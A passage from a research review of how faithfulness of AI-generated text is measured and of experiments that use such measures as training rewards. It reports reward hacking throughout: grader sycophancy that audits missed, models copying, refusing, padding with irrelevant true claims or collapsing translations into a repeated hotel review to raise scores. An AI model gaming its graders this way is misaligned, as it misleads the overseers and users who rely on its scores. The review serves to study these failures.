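The evidence on timing is less direct. Anand and colleagues repeated the removal at different stages of training for two model families. In the Llama and Tulu family, the removal had the strongest effect after fine-tuning on examples, where it lowered Pangram's detection rate by 51 points for college essays and 59 for scientific abstracts. After DPO, the reductions were mostly close to zero. In the OLMo family, the effect was weaker overall, but for news and scientific abstracts it was larger at the later stages.

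They conclude that fine-tuning on examples introduces the most stable part of the style. But these figures measure how easily one direction can remove the style at each stage, not how much of it there is. Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tulu model's texts, so the style remained after DPO. It may have spread across more of the model's internal state.

Anand and colleagues say they can't attribute the polished style to any one part of post-training, such as the example answers, preference training or safety rules. The style needn't come from a reward that favours it, and the same is true of the fluency of Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian policies.

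### Sycophancy when the reward is known

Yao and colleagues couldn't trace the sycophancy of open models to a particular reward. In an experiment Naboulsi describes, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a large, advanced model on 80 tasks that they knew to be open to reward hacking. They flagged "grader sycophancy", reasoning aimed at pleasing whatever was scoring the model, in 27% of episodes. The misbehaviour also spread well beyond the training tasks.

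Here the training cause is clear because the researchers chose it. But they selected the tasks for their flaws, and trying to please a grader differs from telling a user that a bad plan is good. The model looked as well behaved as before in a standard behavioural audit and many other tests, which is the more worrying result for ordinary releases. OpenAI's evaluations had similarly missed GPT-4o's flattery.

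On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an index that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by AI agents working on real tasks. Such an index can show that an agent misrepresents its sources or results, but a developer would have to retrain the same model with a different reward to find out whether the original reward taught it to do so.

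## How faithfulness is measured

To find out whether tuning has made a model less faithful, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the reward. People can check each output against its source, but this is slow, so most studies automate the check. The automatic measures are usually learned models too, and they may respond to surface features just as reward models do.

Suppose a news article says that the council voted seven to two to close the town library and that the closure will save £200,000 a year. A summary reads: "The council voted to close the library. The vote was seven to two. The closure will save £200,000 a year. The building will become flats." The article supports the first three of these four claims but never mentions flats, so the summary scores 0.75.

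A good measure should still give this summary 0.75 if someone rewrites it more smoothly but keeps the same four claims. The score should fall to 0.50 if someone changes "save" to "cost", which reverses one claim.

### Entailment between sentences

A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses an NLI model to score every source sentence against every summary sentence. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, which comes from the source sentence that best supports it, and averages these scores over the summary. In the paper's three-sentence example, the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67.

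Comparing sentence by sentence matters because the NLI model missed the unsupported sentence when it received the same document and summary whole. It gave a 91% probability that the document implied the summary.

A second version learns from the full spread of scores for each summary sentence instead of using only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets with human labels, 5 points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful texts that a measure accepts and the share of unfaithful texts that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

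The simple version gives the library summary a score of about 0.75 if the NLI model makes no mistakes. But suppose a smoother summary puts everything in one sentence: "By seven votes to two, the council decided to close the library, saving £200,000 a year and turning the building into flats." No single sentence in the article implies all of that, so the score drops towards zero, and it would do so even if the summary didn't mention the flats.

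### Questions and answers

Laban and colleagues describe question-based measures as having three steps. One model writes questions, another answers each question once from the source and once from the summary, and the score is the share of questions whose answers match. For "What will the building become?", the second model answers "flats" from the library summary but finds no answer in the article. If the other three claims produce one question each, three of the four questions have matching answers and the score is again 0.75.

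What a measure tests depends on which text its questions come from. FEQA takes its questions from the summary, so it tests whether the summary's content is right. Questions taken from the source test what the summary leaves out. Suppose the article has a fourth sentence reporting that a larger library will open next door. The question "What will open next door?" then has an answer in the article but none in the summary. QuestEval, a later measure, uses both sets of questions.

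### Claims checked one at a time

Claim-based measures split a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define the score of a response y as

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}\big[a\ \text{is supported by}\ C\big]$$

where A_y is the list of claims and C is the source to check them against. With the news article as C, the library summary scores exactly 0.75. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as C and had models write biographies, so their own scores measure factuality. Claims are a finer unit than sentences, which is useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

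Two annotators who labelled the same claims agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model wrote the biographies. An automatic version of the procedure estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. Individual verdicts may be less reliable than this suggests, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score.

The score also depends on how finely the text is split. If an extractor splits "The vote was seven to two" into two claims, that there was a vote and that the result was seven to two, the library summary's score rises to four out of five, or 0.80. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that an earlier tool often made this kind of split and also extracted opinions and trivia, such as "3.2 is a number". Their measure extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, then checks them against Google search results. Human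 raters preferred its lists of claims 93% of the time.

Song and colleagues also guard against very short answers. If S of a response's claims are supported, precision P is S divided by the total number of claims, and recall R is S/K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses. The score is

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses the checking step with a 770-million-parameter model trained on realistic errors that GPT-4 generated for this purpose. The paper reports that the model matches GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. The model also learns to combine information from several source sentences, which the one-sentence library summary requires.

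### LLM judges with the document in hand

An LLM judge can read the source and the response together. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give models a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request they can answer from it. Three judges then each decide whether the document supports every claim in the response. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so the library summary gets 0 instead of 0.75. The final score is the average over the judges and responses.

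The table applies three scoring rules to versions of the library summary, with K set to 4.

| Version of the summary | Share of claims supported | F1@K | All claims supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Smoother wording, same claims | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| "Save" changed to "cost" | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Sentence about flats removed | 1.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Only the first sentence kept | 1.00 | 0.40 | Yes |

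The strict rule suits readers who can't tolerate any error, but it doesn't show that the third version is worse than the first. The plain share gives a perfect score to a summary that has lost most of its content.

Jacovi and colleagues tested several prompts for each judge on about 400 human-labeled responses and chose the prompt that best balanced the two kinds of error. Even with these prompts, the judges missed many failures.

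| Judge | Accuracy | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 45.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 32.3% | 17.2% |

The accuracy figures look good only because most of the test responses were grounded, so a judge that passed every response would have done about as well.

If these error rates carried over to the leaderboard, a model that is fully grounded 80% of the time would score 80% on average across the three judges, because their mistakes happen to cancel. A model that is grounded 60% of the time would score 71%, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as about 9. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same prompts but uses newer judges, so the exact figures no longer apply.

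### Separate marks for accuracy and fluency

Translation evaluators often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which people mark each error in a translation, classify it and rate how serious it is. The scheme separates accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, from fluency errors, such as bad grammar. Translating "save" as "cost" is a serious accuracy error, while clumsy word order is a minor fluency error.

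Scoring accuracy and fluency separately can show directly whether tuning made translations smoother without making them more accurate. A combined score loses this information. If a serious error deducts five points and a minor one deducts one, five clumsy phrases lower the score as much as one reversed meaning.

Polytope is a dataset of news summaries labelled with a version of MQM adapted to summarisation, which has five kinds of accuracy error and three of fluency error. For their benchmark, Laban and colleagues ignored the fluency errors and called a summary consistent only if it had no accuracy errors. By that rule, 6.6% of Polytope's summaries were consistent. In SummEval, another dataset of summaries from the same news collection, annotators rated consistency from 1 to 5, and 90.6% of the summaries got a 5 from every annotator. The two datasets cover different summarisation systems,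 but the gap is so large that the annotation rules probably account for much of it. Only one person labelled each Polytope summary, so agreement between annotators cannot be measured.

### Agreement with human labels

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic checkers on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of 11 human-labelled datasets that *MiniCheck* introduced. The best two were a later 7-billion-parameter model from the MiniCheck series and GPT-4-turbo, with balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. Despite their similar scores, the two often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the collection into 14 parts, and in five of them the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one had flagged as unsupported.

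Checkers' mistakes about single claims add up over a whole response. On summaries of interview transcripts, GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's rate of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points. A whole summary fails if it contains one unsupported claim, and GPT-4-turbo's worst underestimate of the failure rate was 29.8 points. On other datasets, the checkers overestimated the error rate. When Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems, GPT-4-turbo was wrong about whether they differed significantly in 26% of cases, and the MiniCheck model in 20%. But no checker reversed a significant difference in the human labels, so automatic measures are more reliable for detecting large gaps between systems than for estimating how often a system errs.

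Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore more recently in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Two members of their team labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed on only 78%. Where they gave the same label, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It treats a true claim as unsupported if its search finds no evidence, so its scores are probably too low, whereas the FACTS judges often accept unsupported claims.

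Scores also depend on the evidence used to check claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote full-length answers. Two runs of the extraction step on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

#### What the human labels mean

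Human labels are an imperfect standard. Most benchmarks assume that people call a summary faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept summaries that are mostly right. To test this, they had five language models score each summary sentence in four benchmarks. Human labels should correlate best with a summary's lowest sentence score if people follow the strict rule, and with its average score if they go by overall impression.

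The average fitted the human labels better with all five models on two of the benchmarks, but with only three of the five on the other two, which is weak evidence. No correlation was above 0.47, so neither rule describes the labels well.

A manual check by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. Many people would therefore presumably label the library summary faithful, despite its mention of flats. As a result, an equally lenient automatic measure can agree with the labels better than one that catches every error.

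### What else raises the score

Faithfulness measures, like reward models, need to be tested for whether their scores follow content or style. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared learned measures with simple features of the text. For faithfulness, the feature was density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article.

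Density, a measure of how much a summary copies from its source, predicted human ratings about as well on its own as DAE, the better of two learned measures. DAE's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.76) than with human ratings (0.38), as did those of the other measure, FactCC (0.59 and 0.36). Copying and faithfulness often went together in the data, so this reliance on density did little harm overall. When Durmus and colleagues compared 16 summarisation systems in pairs, DAE ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Among systems that were faithful but used their own words, it ordered only 38% correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

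Durmus and colleagues also found measures that relied on length and on perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Those measures rated the general quality of replies in conversation, so the result is not evidence that faithfulness measures favour smooth or long text. Faithfulness measures' bias towards copying may even penalise smooth writing. The rewritten library summary shares fewer phrases with the article than the original summary does, so it could score lower than it should. Changing "save" to "cost" leaves nearly every phrase intact, so the score may barely fall.

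Newer checkers have the same weakness. When Godbole and Jia grouped claims by their overlap with the source, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in heavily copied summaries and long answers. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed greatly from the source. Some checkers split long documents into chunks and process each one separately. This also made MiniCheck more likely to reject claims that draw on widely separated parts of the document.

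#### Corrections against harmless edits

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested how metrics respond to corrected errors and to changes in wording. They used summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and then corrected with minimal edits. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the uncorrected summaries without fixing the errors. A sound metric should score the corrected summaries higher than the originals and give the GPT-4 rewrites about the same score as the originals, except in the few cases where GPT-4 accidentally changed the meaning.

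QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. Scores from SummaC and two trained checkers, UniEval and AlignScore, changed too much after harmless edits. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a negative, such as "did not realize" for "mistakenly believed". Only the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

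Copying an extra sentence from the source into an unfaithful summary often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. When the score is the share of claims that the source supports, a copied sentence should raise it somewhat, taking the library summary from 0.75 to 0.80. But correcting the sentence about flats would take it to 1.00, so the two increases should not be equal.

Score increases from filler are harder to excuse, because filler contains no facts. When Ramprasad and Wallace appended phrases such as "the document discusses", the scores of SummaC and the three trained checkers rose by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as they did after real corrections. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The judge's scores hardly changed.

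The judge had a different problem, sometimes relying on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles that contained false statements, which a faithful summary would repeat. The judge scored a true but unsupported summary above the faithful one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles. The mistake was still rare with altered articles, but the gap between the judge's scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed. A judge like this would be least reliable on fiction, disputed claims and recent news.

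### What a perfect score can miss

When the article includes the fourth sentence, about a larger library opening next door, a summary that reports only the closure, the vote and the saving gets a perfect score for precision, yet its readers will think the town is losing its library. Every statement in the summary is true, but it misleads by leaving out the new library and emphasizing the closure. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant misled customers with true statements in much the same way.

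F1@K would lower the summary's score only if the summary had fewer than K supported claims. It gives every claim equal weight, so three trivial details from the article would make up for the missing sentence. Min and colleagues also weight all claims equally. Questions drawn from the source could reveal the omission, but the measure would still need a way to give the new library more weight than the vote count. In the human evaluation for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rate informativeness separately from faithfulness, and full marks require that no omission "would change the reader's understanding". Raters therefore have to make a judgement about readers as well as compare two texts.

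Irrelevant claims can also raise a score. VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that has nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, the precision of models that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. These figures are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the removals. This problem matters more when developers use such a score as a reward, because a policy can then learn to add true but irrelevant claims.

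### Why intent is harder to measure than faithfulness to a source

FACTS Grounding checks whether a response answers the request, because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. A reply that wind energy is clean but "has some challenges too" is grounded but useless, so the judges disqualify it and it counts as inaccurate.

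This check works when the request states what the user wants, but it can't establish what the user left out. Two people could use the same words to ask for a summary of the library article, when one wants to know how each party voted and the other wants to know whether the children's reading group will continue. A judge that sees only the request and the response must give both people the same verdict for the same summary. It lacks information it needs, like the reward model that never saw the story. At best, it can estimate how many people who write such a request would be satisfied.

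Faithfulness to a source is easier to measure than faithfulness to what a user meant. The source is a fixed text, and a checker can usually use it to settle each claim separately, so two people who disagree can look at the same sentence. The user's intent is often not written down. The user may be the only person who knows it, and may not fully recognise it until they see an answer that gets it wrong. Ma and colleagues could test whether responses met individual needs only because those needs were on record.

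## Experiments that use faithfulness measures as rewards

Developers can use a faithfulness measure as a reward instead of human preferences. This removes the raters' preference for polished writing from the reward, but a policy can exploit the measure's weaknesses too, for example by cutting every summary to one well-supported sentence.

### Entailment as a reward for summaries

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, dates the idea of using faithfulness measures as rewards to at least 2018. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) tested it on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as summaries of the rest. Only about 20% of these summaries follow from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported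 details.

The team first trained an 11-billion-parameter model to imitate the XSum summaries, then tuned it with reinforcement learning. The reward for a summary y of an article x was

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)+\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where P is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the article implies the summary. The other term penalises drift from the imitation model, and α sets its weight. For the human evaluation, three people judged each of 100 summaries per model.

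| Measure | Imitation only | Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | Entailment reward, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the NLI model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
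| Density (average length of copied passages) | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of supported summaries rose by 31 points according to the NLI model and by 29 according to human raters, so most of the gain was real. But raters still rejected over 40% of summaries from a model whose output the NLI model almost always accepted. Raters had instructions to reject a summary for any slight deviation, which explains part of the gap. The NLI model also missed small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained an addition of this kind, and the NLI model had accepted most of those 28, so further training on the same reward couldn't remove such errors.

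The summaries became 18% shorter without much more copying. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the NLI model's classification of a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, so astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Raters found the shorter summaries more concise and better at covering what mattered, so they apparently didn't miss these details, which may be because many of them were invented.

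A model with 220 million parameters did much worse under the same reward. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the references, a form of reward hacking.

### When copying earns the reward

Copying was a minor issue in these one-sentence summaries, but it became the main shortcut when Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write longer answers from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. Before any tuning, sentences that the models had written themselves were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences copied from the passages. Write s_a for the share of self-written sentences with support, s_c for the share of copied ones and ρ for the proportion of an answer's sentences that are copied. The reward is then

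$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

If 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 95% of those it copies are supported, copying half of the answer raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.875 without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

The team trained mainly with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. An "empty" sentence is one that follows from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how well the answers matched the known correct ones.

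| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

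Every method raised the reward but made the answers shorter and less often correct. A penalty on copying reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

Part of the problem is that GRPO rewards whole answers. When an answer scores well, all of its sentences become more likely, including any copied or empty ones. GRPO raised the probability of 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself, but also of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the empty ones, counting only sentences whose probability changed.

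Pham and colleagues therefore reward each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The algorithm then compares its credit with that of every other sentence sampled for the same question. Across four models and five datasets, this lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Both figures come from checkers that were not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors.

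Although grounding improved, two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated them only on a par with the untuned model's. The test for copying checks for word-for-word matches, so a policy under stronger optimisation pressure might learn to reword passages just enough to pass.

### Rewards that count true claims

When a question comes without a source document, developers can use a claim-based score as the reward. The simplest is precision, S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. FLAME, a method from 2024, ranks answers to factual prompts by this share and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. FactAlign, from the same year, labels an answer good if its F1@K score, with K set to 100, beats the model's own average. It also labels individual sentences. FactGRPO (2026) uses

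$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

and adds up to 0.1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, which is meant to keep it relevant.

That bonus is too small to prevent padding. Suppose an answer makes five relevant claims, three of them supported. It earns 3/6, or 0.50, plus at most 0.10 for relevance. If the policy adds five true claims about something else, the answer earns 8/11, or 0.73, even without the bonus.

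KnowRL and FAITH, both from 2026, score short answers and give credit for "I don't know" responses. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p averages 3p − 1 points per attempt, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds.

#### What held up in the reruns

Amatya and colleagues reran all five methods, first as closely as they could to the original set-ups.

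| Method | Measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Factuality of biographies, compared with ordinary DPO | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary DPO on general instructions | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100, compared with the starting model | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions | +2.6 points | +3.7 points |
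| FactGRPO | Precision of biographies | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FAITH | Precision on questions the model seems to know | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the methods' results were fully reproduced. FLAME's gain in factuality was reproduced, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness was not. FactAlign's released model improved on its starting model by 2.7 points.

The KnowRL model's SimpleQA score was more than double the original model's, even though it gave fewer correct answers. Scores in this test leave out the questions a model declines. The original model attempted about 449 of 500 questions and got 9 right, while the KnowRL model attempted 35 and got 2 right.

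Some of the failures may be due to differences between the reruns and the original experiments. The FactGRPO rerun used about a tenth of the published amount of training, and the FactAlign rerun left out the general preference data that the original had mixed in. The FLAME rerun used substitute reward models, which may also have hurt its results.

The team then trained every method on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each on the same four sets of prompts. Only two improvements over the untuned model were statistically significant, both on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. FAITH's improvement was an artefact of answers so short that they averaged less than one claim each. FactGRPO raised F1@K by 0.017, but this gain disappeared when the team changed K from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lowered accuracy by about 18 points and FAITH by about 25. These results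 come from one training run per method, with small budgets, so they don't rule out gains at full scale.

#### Filler, brevity and disagreement

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance.

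It is less clear that training taught the model to do this. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such filler, but the share was 36% to 46% for every model that wrote at length. The reward favors padding, so a longer run might have produced more of it, but this run apparently didn't.

The fine-tuning examples explain FAITH's brevity better than its reward does. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the reward model credits brevity because it accepts an answer that contains only part of the correct one. However, the average biography had already fallen from 274 words to 3 after the model was fine-tuned on short example answers, and it stayed at 3 during reinforcement learning.

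The five rewards also ranked the models' answers differently. FLAME's reward gave the untuned model's answers a higher average score than FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards gave their highest scores to FLAME's answers, although FLAME had not significantly beaten the untuned model on any benchmark. FactGRPO's reward ranked its own model's answers first only because the other models' answers failed a formatting check. If all five rewards measured factuality well, they should have ranked the answers in roughly the same order.

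### Training translation systems on learned metrics

Translation is a useful test because researchers have long scored accuracy and fluency separately. Many now use a learned metric that combines the two. BLEURT, for example, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of a translation by comparing it with a human reference translation, without using the source text.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to score well on translation metrics. The model generates 12 candidate translations for each source sentence, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When they trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words and phrases, fell to zero.

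The model translated many unrelated sentences as a German hotel review praising the location and the staff. Two versions of the review, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. Hotel reviews were common in the model's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce, and the team suspects that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias.

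The review is mostly fluent, apart from a nonsense word that means roughly "help-helpful". But metrics can also reward text that isn't fluent. Training a German-to-English model on BARTScore, which rates a text by how likely a language model is to generate it, produced strings of "Mallorca! Mallorca! Mallorca!". However, training on BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, and training on COMET, another learned metric, lowered BLEU by only 15% in translation from English to German.

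#### When the metric also does the grading

Less extreme distortions are harder to notice, especially if developers use the same metric to improve a system and to evaluate it. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this reuse of a metric "metric interference". They had a translation model produce 20 Chinese versions of each English sentence and used COMET to choose among them. The system's COMET score rose by 1.2 points, a gain that would normally mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But its BLEURT score fell by 0.3 points, and its translations overlapped less with the reference translations.

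Evaluating with a related metric doesn't fully solve the problem, because neural metrics tend to have similar training data and designs. On individual sentences, selection by BLEURT distorted COMET scores much as selection by COMET did. A comparison with human scores showed the same kind of distortion. Using a metric to filter training data did less harm. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

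#### The trade-off between accuracy and naturalness

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a metric without such blind spots would face a conflict between preserving meaning and sounding natural. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" means that the speaker's teacher, a woman, is nice. The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd.

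They define a system's accuracy as minus its average difference Δ from the meaning of the source or reference. Its naturalness is minus the distance D between the distribution of all its output, Q_y, and the distribution of text originally written in the target language, R_y. The best accuracy available to any system with naturalness of at least N is

$$A(N)=\max_{Q}\big\{-\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta]\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad -D(Q_y,R_y)\ge N$$

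Requiring more naturalness leaves fewer systems to choose from, so A(N) cannot rise as N increases. If D is a convex function of the system's output distribution, each further step in naturalness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the last.

The formula alone doesn't prove that there is a tradeoff, because A(N) could be constant. The proof also depends on the fact that a perfectly accurate system's output reflects the source language, since English translated from Japanese has different content from English translated from German. The distribution of ordinary English doesn't depend on the source language, so it will almost never exactly match the distribution of the system's output.

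Naturalness in this sense is a property of a system's output as a whole. A system that ignored the source and produced random German sentences would be perfectly natural but useless for translation. The hotel-review translator isn't even natural, because it repeats the same review far more often than Germans would.

Human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition, fit the theory. Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems but tended to move in opposite directions among the best, most clearly in translations from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. A system from the company Unbabel, which Flamich and colleagues describe as clearly optimised for COMET, led on the automatic metrics, but human raters preferred other systems. They rated its accuracy highly and its fluency lower. Optimising for COMET, a learned score, seems to have lowered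 its fluency rather than its accuracy, though the systems differed in many other ways, so COMET may not be the only reason.

### Why faithfulness rewards favour saying less

Rewards trained on human preferences often make answers longer, whereas rewards for faithfulness tend to make them shorter. Roit and colleagues found both effects in one comparison of Reddit post summaries. Summaries from their imitation model averaged 27.7 tokens, compared with 26.6 from their entailment-trained model and 37.1 from OpenAI's earlier model trained on human preferences. On a question-based measure of faithfulness that none of the models had trained on, the preference-trained model scored 74.2, about the same as the imitation model's 74.3, while the entailment-trained model scored 77.6. The models differed in size and design, so the reward may not account for all of the difference in length.

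A little arithmetic explains the pull towards brevity. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected share only if

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1}>\frac{S}{T},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{S}{T}$$

Once 90% of an answer's claims have support, adding one that is 85% likely to be right lowers the expected reward. The policy scores higher on average if it leaves that claim out or replaces it with something almost certain to pass, such as a copied sentence or a truism. Declining to answer avoids the risk altogether if the scoring rule doesn't penalise it. Preference rewards don't work this way, and an extra paragraph that merely looks informative may raise the score.

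### Combinations that have helped

The most common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with mixed results. In Roit and colleagues' experiments, it kept the largest model's summaries close to their original length while still improving faithfulness, but it failed to do so for the smallest model. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, it replaced copying with refusals and empty sentences.

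Combining metrics worked better. The repeated hotel reviews disappeared when Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT together with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of the translation and reference by meaning. Apparently, translations that one metric wrongly scored highly got low scores on the other. Giving 40% to 60% of the weight to ordinary training on reference translations also prevented the repetition. But Yan and colleagues evaluated the results only with automatic metrics, and part of the evidence that BLEURT plus COMET works best comes from COMET itself and from UniTE, a metric built on the same language model. Given Pombal and colleagues' findings, human raters need to confirm those gains.

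FactAlign's results suggest that factuality rewards may also need to be combined with general preference data. FactAlign reported a gain of 24.8 points when training included that data. Without it, FactAlign reported a loss of 0.4 points, and Amatya and colleagues reported a loss of 2.6.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that in models that reason step by step before answering, GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone increased unsupported reasoning, even when the answer was correct. Adding rewards for individual steps reduced the problem in small models, though the evaluation relied partly on LLM judges. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic and penalized length. Two of the researchers read 200 of the summaries to check whether the model was just repeating topic words,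 and found no sign of it.

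## Experiments that remove surface bias from reward models

Developers who keep using human preferences can instead try to remove the surface bias from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by retraining on counterexamples. Other methods adjust the score, edit the reward model's internal state, reweight its training pairs or make it write a comparison before it outputs a judgment. Most of these methods reduce the bias they target, but it is much harder to show that they improve the policy.

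### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest repair charges a fixed price for every token. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests it in the form

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where n(y) is the number of tokens in the response. If λ is 4, an answer that is 100 tokens longer needs four extra points from the reward model to break even. The penalty works with any reward model and needs no retraining. But the developer has to choose λ, and useful words cost as much as padding.

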